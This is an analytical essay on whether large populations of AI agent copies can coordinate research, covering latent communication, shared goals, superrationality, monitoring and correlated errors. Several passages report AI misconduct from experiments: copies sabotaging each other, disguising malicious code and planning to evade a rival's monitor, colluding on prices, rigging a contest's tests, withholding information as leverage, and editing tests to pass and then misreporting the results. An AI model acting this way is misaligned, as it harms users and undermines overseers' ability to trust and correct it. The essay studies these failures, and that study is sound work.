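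Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single agents and teams that communicated in text. It used 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens and ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast. Fu and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form a different model could use. Their method was about 3.1–5.4% more accurate than passing text and 2.5 times as fast on average.

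Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used the message, though. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether it did by giving the receiver the wrong cache. They made up facts that only the sender saw, such as which of four invented names went with an invented code word. With the right cache, the receiver in the main test answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant facts, it got 23–25%, no better than guessing. This shows that LatentMAS can transmit information. But receivers given the same facts as plain text also scored about 100%, so the test gives no reason to prefer caches for simple facts.

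However, on ordinary benchmark questions, which the receiver could work out alone, replacing the right cache with one from another question changed average accuracy by no more than about 1.5 points in any test. On medical exam questions, a blank cache lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. Most of the benefit apparently came from having a well-formed cache, whatever it was about.

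Other systems did worse when the receiver needed the sender's private facts. Cheng and colleagues tested the translator that Fu and colleagues had released and detected no transfer of these facts. KVComm, which passes on the cache from only some of a model's layers, reached about 32% accuracy, compared with about 23% with a mismatched cache.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about LatentMAS. One model gained 15 points on a set of mathematics problems when it received messages, but kept more than half of that gain when the messages came from different problems. On easier school mathematics, the right content helped a smaller model and seemed to hurt a larger one, although those samples had only 100 and 60 questions.

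The savings in time and tokens are better established than the gains in accuracy. The content of a cache would matter for research agents, because they often know things that their colleagues don't. But none of these experiments shows that an agent would learn more about a colleague's month of difficult research from a cache than from a good written report.

### What direct exchange costs

People can't read a cache, but when agents communicate in text, a developer can follow their messages, find the step where a project went wrong and check for unsafe plans. Software can check text too. Claude Code scans every subagent's final report for passages that imitate system messages or mention permission settings, because a subagent may have picked up hostile instructions from a web page. Liu expects developers to keep text wherever humans need oversight and to use internal states for intermediate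 messages. *HyLaT* (2026) presents a compromise in which agents send detailed information as internal states and short, critical points as text.

The models also have to be compatible. According to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), copies of one model can share caches directly, while different models generally need their internal representations to be aligned in some way. That favours populations of copies. Fine-tuning agents for different jobs gives them more to tell each other, but it could also make direct exchange harder.

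Even identical copies can't easily pool what they learn in parallel. A cache normally records one continuous text, and each entry depends on what came before it. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) points out that caches from separate workers don't form one continuous text, so a central agent can't simply join them and continue. LatentMAS passes one growing cache down a chain of agents, which is easier than combining a hundred caches that were built separately.

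### Hayek's knowledge problem

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows about surplus stock, and a shipper knows which trucks are half empty. Much of this knowledge changes by the hour, and some of it is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the person on the spot.

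Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens both obstacles to central control by turning local knowledge into data or model weights that can be transferred, and by letting headquarters process far more of the information it receives. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

Their model compares a firm in which headquarters owns everything with one in which N local managers own their own units. Let m be the factor by which central direction raises the value of a manager's effort, a the share of that value which a manager could get without headquarters, and K the number of units that headquarters can keep track of. If knowledge can travel and the units are alike, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

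m > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Take 100 units and set a at 0.1. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the value of local effort by more than 5.5 before the condition holds. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, a factor of just over 1.1 is enough. (The numbers are illustrative, and central ownership may also win below these thresholds.)

Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to give out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite and decided there what each should stock. Retailers make these decisions every day and can soon tell from sales whether they were right, which is much less true of choosing a research direction.

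The argument fits agents better than shops, because copying an agent also copies its tacit skill, without anybody having to put the skill into words. If one agent has become unusually good at running some experiment, a developer can copy it and use the copy wherever that experiment is needed, whereas Hayek's shopkeeper could only be in one shop.

But some knowledge never reaches the agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list physical dexterity, reading other people and rare cases with little data as areas where humans may keep an advantage, although they expect this advantage to shrink. A technician who can hear that a pump is about to fail has knowledge of this kind, and a laboratory run by software would need either the technician or a microphone good enough to pick up the same sound. Distance can also keep knowledge from arriving in time, since a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from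 Earth.

The agents' own discoveries are also dispersed. They are all on record, so in principle a central agent could read everything, but it couldn't hold it all in context at once. An example log in Anthropic's documentation shows an agent with 167,189 tokens in its context. A thousand such agents would hold about 167 million tokens, while the largest contexts that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite hold about a million, or 0.6% of the total. The central agent would have to rely on summaries, as a human executive does, or search the logs for whatever seemed relevant. Searching works when the central agent knows what to look for. If an agent came across something unexpected and didn't think to report it, the others would probably never find out.

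## Whether copies of one model share goals and can rely on each other

An agent's discovery can help others only if the agent is willing and able to share it. Human firms can't take that willingness for granted, so they spend a lot of money and attention securing it. The third premise of the argument for cheap coordination is that copies of one model pursue the same aim. If so, a developer running a laboratory of copies could avoid most of that spending.

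### What firms pay to keep people working towards one aim

Firms monitor their employees because someone on a fixed salary may prefer to work less, or to work on something more interesting than what the firm needs. They also write contracts that tie pay to results. These work well in sales, where results are easy to count, but badly in research, where a good experiment often fails. Researchers lobby for their own group's budget, argue about credit and sometimes hold back a result until they can publish it under their own names. Employees can also leave and use what they learned to compete with the firm.

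AI companies have lost researchers to competitors and startups. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot startup Character.AI, and moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in June 2026, according to The Information. Jerry Tworek left OpenAI and started a new AI laboratory, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. A firm that worries about such departures has a reason to tell each researcher less about its other projects, which makes knowledge harder to share.

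Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, assumes that AI models will "presumably not be tempted" to leave a leading laboratory and start competitors. He adds that, according to some growth models, this would help technological development tremendously. The assumption is reasonable, since today's agents have no savings or careers and can't resign. The people who run the agents could still leave, although an automated laboratory would have fewer such people.

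Copies should therefore avoid nearly all the cost of departures. They should also avoid most of the cost of performance pay, because they don't draw wages. Whether they avoid monitoring and politics depends on whether they really have the same goals.

### Why the same weights don't guarantee the same goal

Copies have the same weights, but an agent gets much of its immediate goal from its prompt. If a developer tells one copy to make a program faster and another to keep the code simple, the two copies will disagree about any change that makes the program faster but more complicated. Human firms create the same conflict, often on purpose, when they separate engineering from quality control.

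Even identical prompts can give copies different goals. "Finish my task as soon as possible" refers to a different task for each agent that reads it, so a hundred copies sharing one set of processors would have a reason to compete for them. "Finish the laboratory's most urgent task" refers to the same task for all of them. Patel assumes goals of this second kind in claiming that the workers in an automated firm would all want what the chief executive wants.

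Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of agents was asked to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they competed by writing programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

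In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting goals. Each had to translate the same Python program into a different language, and at first none knew the others existed. Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and shutting down competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone.

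Each model went through 120 episodes of up to four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended by force, for example when one agent locked the others out, or never settled. Greater general ability didn't reliably prevent the fighting, since the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace.

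Truces could also be bad for the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest to find the best-performing language. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The agents that lost then gave up on what their users had asked for.

A developer who runs thousands of agents for many users, or who lets agents write instructions for other agents, will probably sometimes give agents contradictory instructions by accident, without any of them seeing what the others were told.

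### How copies with different goals could still cooperate

Copies that want different things might still cooperate because they think alike. Suppose two copies, A and B, work on separate projects and each cares only about its own. Each starts with a payoff of 1 and can clean up data that the other needs. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The table lists A's payoff first.

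| | B helps | B doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A doesn't help | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by not helping, and the same is true for B. If both reason this way, they get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both helped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call helping "cooperating" and not helping "defecting".

But A and B face exactly the same problem, so if they reason in the same way they should reach the same answer. Each can then ignore the two outcomes in which only one of them helps. That leaves 2 if both help and 1 if neither does, so both should help. Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, called people who reason like this superrational. He wrote that if reasoning guides him to cooperate, "it will guide everyone to say C" (quoted in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*,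 a LessWrong forum post).

The two agents don't have to be perfectly alike for helping to be the better choice. If A expects B to make the same choice as A with probability p, helping is worth 2p to A on average, and not helping is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Helping is therefore better if p is above 3/4.

Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, so it shouldn't help even an exact copy of itself. Evidential decision theory allows A to treat its choice as evidence of what B will do, which favours helping.

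Language models disagree about it too. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, described a single round of the prisoner's dilemma to nine models and told them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. (There were only ten samples per setting, so the exact rates are rough.)

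The models were also easy to fool. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses. Cooperation also became much harder with more than two players, which matters more for large populations. Kundu and colleagues derive a limit on how much a group can lose compared with the best strategy all its members could share. If b is the chance that one agent changes its strategy when another does, a group of n agents loses at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range between an agent's best and worst payoffs. When b is 99%, this limit is 1% for two agents and 63% for a hundred. The limit describes the worst case, and in some games, including the prisoner's dilemma, much lower similarity is enough for full cooperation.

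Computer programs may be able to verify each other's behaviour. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If players A and B both submit IsMeBot, they get 2 each. If A switches to any other program, B's IsMeBot defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. The idea goes back to at least 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

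IsMeBot cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own, so if somebody adds a comment to one copy, the two copies will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) gets around this with programs that decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other. They can cooperate even if their code differs, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents another program of this type and attributes the gain to transparency, which lets each player make its cooperation depend on something it has verified about the other.

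Today's agents don't meet these conditions. Nobody can inspect billions of weights and prove how an agent will act, and the weights are only part of the program. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy would need the same model at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions. Two agents with different jobs start with different instructions and soon have different contexts too. The simple version of superrationality also applies only to symmetrical problems. If A's data would take ten times as long to clean as B's, the two agents don't face the same choice.

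Thinking alike can be a handicap when agents need to do different things. Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers twenty leading thinkers a prize on condition that exactly one of them claims it, and forbids them to communicate. The best strategy they can share is for each to claim it with probability 1/20, which gives only a 38% chance that exactly one will. Copies that need to divide up research need something to tell them apart, even if it is just a number from 1 to 20. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop."

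Agents may also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each tried to maximise its own profit and all paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board. But although similarity makes copies more likely to act alike, this can also hurt them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

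How often they cooperate depends a lot on the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Which company made a model was a predictor of its cooperation rate, so developers may have a good deal of control over this, whether or not they have tried to use it.

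### A test in which helping costs nothing

Much of the help researchers give each other, such as sending a colleague a file, poses no dilemma because it takes almost no effort. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether copies of one model would help each other when helping was this easy.

Ten copies played for 20 rounds. They started with 100 pieces of information divided among them, and each agent always had two tasks that required four pieces each. A public directory listed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as it liked, at no cost. Senders kept a copy of whatever they sent. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. The payment for a task went to the agent that submitted it, so an agent neither gained nor lost by helping another.

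The best strategy was obviously to request everything needed, answer every request and submit tasks immediately. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. The table shows how close each model came to that average. In the last two columns, software handled one side of the exchange and the agents did the rest.

| Model | Share of the best possible result | Software makes all requests | Software answers all requests |
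|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

More capable models didn't reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 scored about a third as high as o3-mini, a weaker model. The model knew how to do the tasks, since it reached 94.9% when software answered its requests, but it reached only 15.2% when software made the requests and the agents just had to answer. It may have chosen to hold information back. In 39.3% of its recorded private thoughts, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote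 about doing either.

Yadav and colleagues think o3-mini's main problem was also a failure to cooperate, but this is less convincing. In the ordinary test it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. Its output fell by about two-thirds when software made the requests, so it may simply have struggled to handle so many. Other experiments suggest that poor reasoning can look like unwillingness. According to *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models without extended reasoning cooperated only about 60% of the time in a game where cooperating is the best move whatever the other player does.

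Simple changes helped a lot. When the instructions spelled out the best strategy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit when ready), GPT-5-mini doubled its output and reached about 77% of the best possible result. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the best possible result. Such incentives are much cheaper for agents than for people, because the agents' bonus was just a number in the experiment and no one had to pay it.

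Yadav and colleagues also doubled the group to 20 agents and concluded that larger groups had serious trouble coordinating, but the figures they compare measure different things. They report that "pipeline efficiency" fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. With 10 agents, efficiency is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had the necessary information. With 20 agents, the figures equal the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the best possible total.

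A consistent measure is the share of the best possible result. When the group grew from 10 to 20 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 78.9% to 73.1% on this measure, and o3-mini from 50.4% to 46.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell further, from 64.7% to 50.9%. DeepSeek-R1 completed about as many tasks with 20 agents as with 10, and o3 improved slightly, from 16.9% to 18.3%. Doubling the group usually lowered performance, but for most models the loss was modest. All eight models are well behind the best available in late 2026.

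### What groups of Claude agents achieved together

In one of Anthropic's experiments with larger groups, 45 agents worked together to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They had the same prompt and could use a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings before a separate agent made the final decision. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

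That is about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of the group's findings were in areas the independent agents had not been assigned to search. Within the assigned areas, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. The group had both a forum and a free choice of where to search, so we can't tell from the experiment how much communication helped. The agents did build their own tools and learn to specialise. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so it would make sense to use both.

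Writing a program together is harder than looking for flaws in one, because flaws in different parts are mostly independent, while one agent's changes can break another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and counted how many of their proposed changes made it into the shared version. In groups of 80, the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes, but these often conflicted, and the agents abandoned most of them.

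Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but they did so by mostly keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and incomprehensible interfaces.

Agents with a shared aim can also fail to use what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have changed the decision. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the other models' groups did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every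 time. No agent had a reason to hide what it knew, so better incentives wouldn't have solved the problem. Human groups make the same mistake. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows and settle on an answer too early.

### Why copies still have to check each other

Human firms monitor people partly because their interests differ, but agents need monitoring even if they share the same interests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Training can encourage this if it rewards work that looks successful. For example, an agent might learn to edit a test so that its program passes, and then report that the program works. Its copies would have the same tendency, and a copy that relied on the report would be misled just as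 a person would.

Small error rates add up when results depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of reports are false and a project relies on 50 of them. There is then a 64% chance that at least one is false. A check that catches nine out of ten false reports would reduce that to about 10%. Some checks take far more work than others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof with little computation, but repeating every experiment once would roughly double a laboratory's spending on experiments.

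Agents can also catch false reports by comparing sources, and newer models are better at this. Anthropic had an agent make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so the agent could notice contradictions. Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

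Copying makes one kind of monitoring easier. Shulman proposes testing some copies exhaustively and then trusting the rest, which is impossible with human employees. If a saved agent makes 20 false reports in 10,000 test runs, its developer can expect a rate of about 0.2% from other copies in similar situations. If the developer finds a way to train the fault out, every future copy benefits. But the estimate becomes less reliable as copies gain different experience, or if they behave differently when they suspect a test. Using one copy to check another is also risky, because they share blind spots.

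Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group, and that agents lack the norms, reputations and laws that give people reasons for restraint. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation coordinated with each other unprompted. Developers therefore have to monitor communication between agents as well as each agent's work.

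## What is lost when every researcher thinks alike

A copy that checks another copy's work will miss many of the errors it would have made itself. This is part of a wider objection to the fourth premise, that the remaining losses grow slowly as the number of agents rises. The similarity that makes copies of one model easy to coordinate may also make them repeat each other's ideas and mistakes. If so, the thousandth agent could be much less useful than the tenth, even if coordinating them takes no effort.

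### Averaging judgements that share errors

Suppose n agents each estimate how much a proposed change would speed up some software, and each estimate is typically off by 20 percentage points. Let v be the variance of one agent's error, and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all the estimates then has variance

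v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the errors were unrelated, the variance would be v/n. The group is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent agents:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective number of independent agents is 9.9. Adding more agents can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which here is 10.

| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit |
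|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the average of 1,000 estimates would typically be off by 6.4 points, compared with 0.6 if the errors were unrelated. A hundred agents would get it to 6.6 points, so the other 900 would add almost nothing. (If all the agents also overestimate everything by 10 points, averaging doesn't remove any of that.)

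Errors by different language models often have correlations well above 0.1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation of errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

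Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But larger panels didn't help: *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar questions. Better models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models are more likely to agree when both are wrong.

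### When one success is enough

The formula applies when a group has to average or vote because nobody can tell which answer is right. In research, it is often possible to check an answer instead. If a thousand agents look for a proof and one finds it, a computer can check the proof, and the 999 failures don't matter. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%.

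However, copies might all solve the same 1% of problems and fail on the rest, so a thousand copies would solve no more problems than a single copy. A search by many agents is therefore limited by how often they all fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this rate for 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%.

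Chen's results also show how much the benefit of having different models depends on being able to check answers. On another test, the best of 15 models got 85% of the questions right, but for 97% of the questions, at least one model was right. Someone who could always recognise a correct answer would therefore have scored 12 points higher than the best model. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four kinds of software that predicted which model to trust, and they gained almost nothing.

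Economists have studied a similar problem in weapons development. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that it may be most efficient for the US Air Force to run competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development. The case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which approach was best and could build prototypes for a small fraction of the total cost. Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that the best number of approaches to fund rises when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to work. In one of Scherer's models, where a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials also rises as the cost per trial falls.

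The low cost of running agents is therefore a reason to try more approaches, as long as the agents think of different ones. Five approaches that each have an independent 20% chance of working give a 67% chance that at least one does. If five teams all choose the same approach, the chance may be little better than 20%. The wartime atomic bomb project developed several ways of enriching uranium at once, which was a better plan than putting every team on one of them.

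### Hong and Page on diversity

Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, agents looked for the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a ring. Each agent could check only three distances ahead, and when it got stuck, the next agent continued from the same place. Ten randomly chosen agents reached an average of about 94.5 out of 100, while the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6. The best agents did worse as a group because they checked similar distances and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved that the random group wins under certain conditions.

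The mathematician Abigail Thompson made the main criticism in 2014, when she argued that the theorem's assumptions almost contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that wherever one agent gets stuck, another in the pool can do better. Also, when the pool is large enough, the "best" group consists of copies of the single best agent. That comparison is unfair for an employer, who can't hire the same person ten times, but it is close to the choice an AI developer faces. The assumption that another agent can do better is still a problem, because another model may get stuck on the same research question. In later simulations by the philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues, groups of the best agents did better when the numbers varied smoothly enough for skill on one problem to carry over to another.

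### How similar the ideas are

The best-known evidence on whether models have different ideas comes from ordinary chat requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

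Comparing answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests makes the models look more alike than they are. Two answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they score as highly similar even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of answers with clearly different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. But nobody had compared the models with people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of the models' answers compared time to a river, but people have also made that comparison since Heraclitus.

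*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compared research ideas from AI agents with human papers. Five agent systems were run on five models, with five published papers as the starting point for each run, and produced 219,655 proposals in 155 research areas. The average distance in meaning between two proposals in the same area was 7.5% smaller than between two human papers (0.554 versus 0.599). This gap appeared in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The proposals were also closer to their starting papers than later human papers citing those same papers were. Four of the five models were fairly small, but the gap was wider for the fifth, GPT-5.4.

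The 7.5% gap doesn't show how many distinct ideas a very large population would produce. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a thousand proposals could each look novel compared with the literature and still follow a handful of templates. The gap may also widen with scale. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites an experiment by Moon and colleagues in which each additional AI essay added fewer new ideas than each additional human essay, and the difference grew with the number of essays. If the same is true of research ideas, the fourth premise is doubtful, although writing essays is quite different from doing research.

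Agents seem to vary more when they carry out a study than when they have to think of one. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the study 20 times from an identical prompt. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Claude Code averaged 53 models per run, so part of this variety came from thoroughness within each run rather than differences between copies.

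### A thousand agents that agreed without being told to

Even agents that start with different views may give them up when they see what the others think. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, assigned at random. The software repeatedly picked an agent, showed it what all the others currently favoured and asked it to choose again, without telling it to agree with them.

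For nearly every model, the chance of choosing option A was close to

½ × (tanh(βm) + 1),

where m is the share of agents favouring A minus the share favouring B, and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of the group favours A, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 3 then chooses A 77% of the time, so A's lead tends to grow until almost everyone agrees. With β = 1, it chooses A just under 60% of the time, and the lead doesn't grow.

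For most models, the majority force weakened as groups got larger. Llama 3 70B could reach full agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o up to about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo up to about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had more than enough majority force to agree at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to trouble perceiving the majority among so many opinions, although De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in performance on simple counting tasks. If perception is the problem, showing agents a running total of opinions might let much larger groups agree.

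The human groups that De Marzo and colleagues use for comparison, which have 150 to 300 members, do much more together than choose between two letters, as the AI agents did. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

Following the majority is useful for arbitrary choices, such as which file format a laboratory should use, but harmful when the majority is wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up experiment with easy visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone, but they began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen those answers. In another follow-up, a few stubborn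 agents changed a whole group's position, and the change was permanent even though the researchers later removed those agents.

When agents conform to each other's answers, the correlation between their errors (ρ) rises. If a thousand agents see each other's answers before giving their own, their combined answer may be little more reliable than a single agent's. Developers can avoid much of this by collecting the agents' answers separately before any discussion.

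### Making agents think differently

Trammell accepts that today's agents are too alike. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, they would all have the same biases. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins would have. The two men argued for years about whether the theory was complete, and Bohr had to find answers to Einstein's objections. A hundred Einsteins would probably have agreed on those objections, and nobody would have answered them.

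But Trammell expects AI teams to become more diverse than human ones eventually, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than brains. Developers could diversify models through fine-tuning and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works. This forecast is plausible, but the simpler remedies researchers have tested so far have had mixed results.

The easiest remedy is to vary the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of answers nearly tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly reports that creative prompts made individual ideas more novel but left the models' solutions similar to one another.

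Assigning roles can even backfire. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents discuss and write research proposals. Teams playing experts from different fields produced the least variety, with an effective number of 4.7 distinct proposals, compared with 8.1 for teams playing junior researchers, though the experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality. Increasing team size from three agents to seven raised the effective number only from about 3.1 to 3.3, although each discussion produced just one proposal whatever the team's size.

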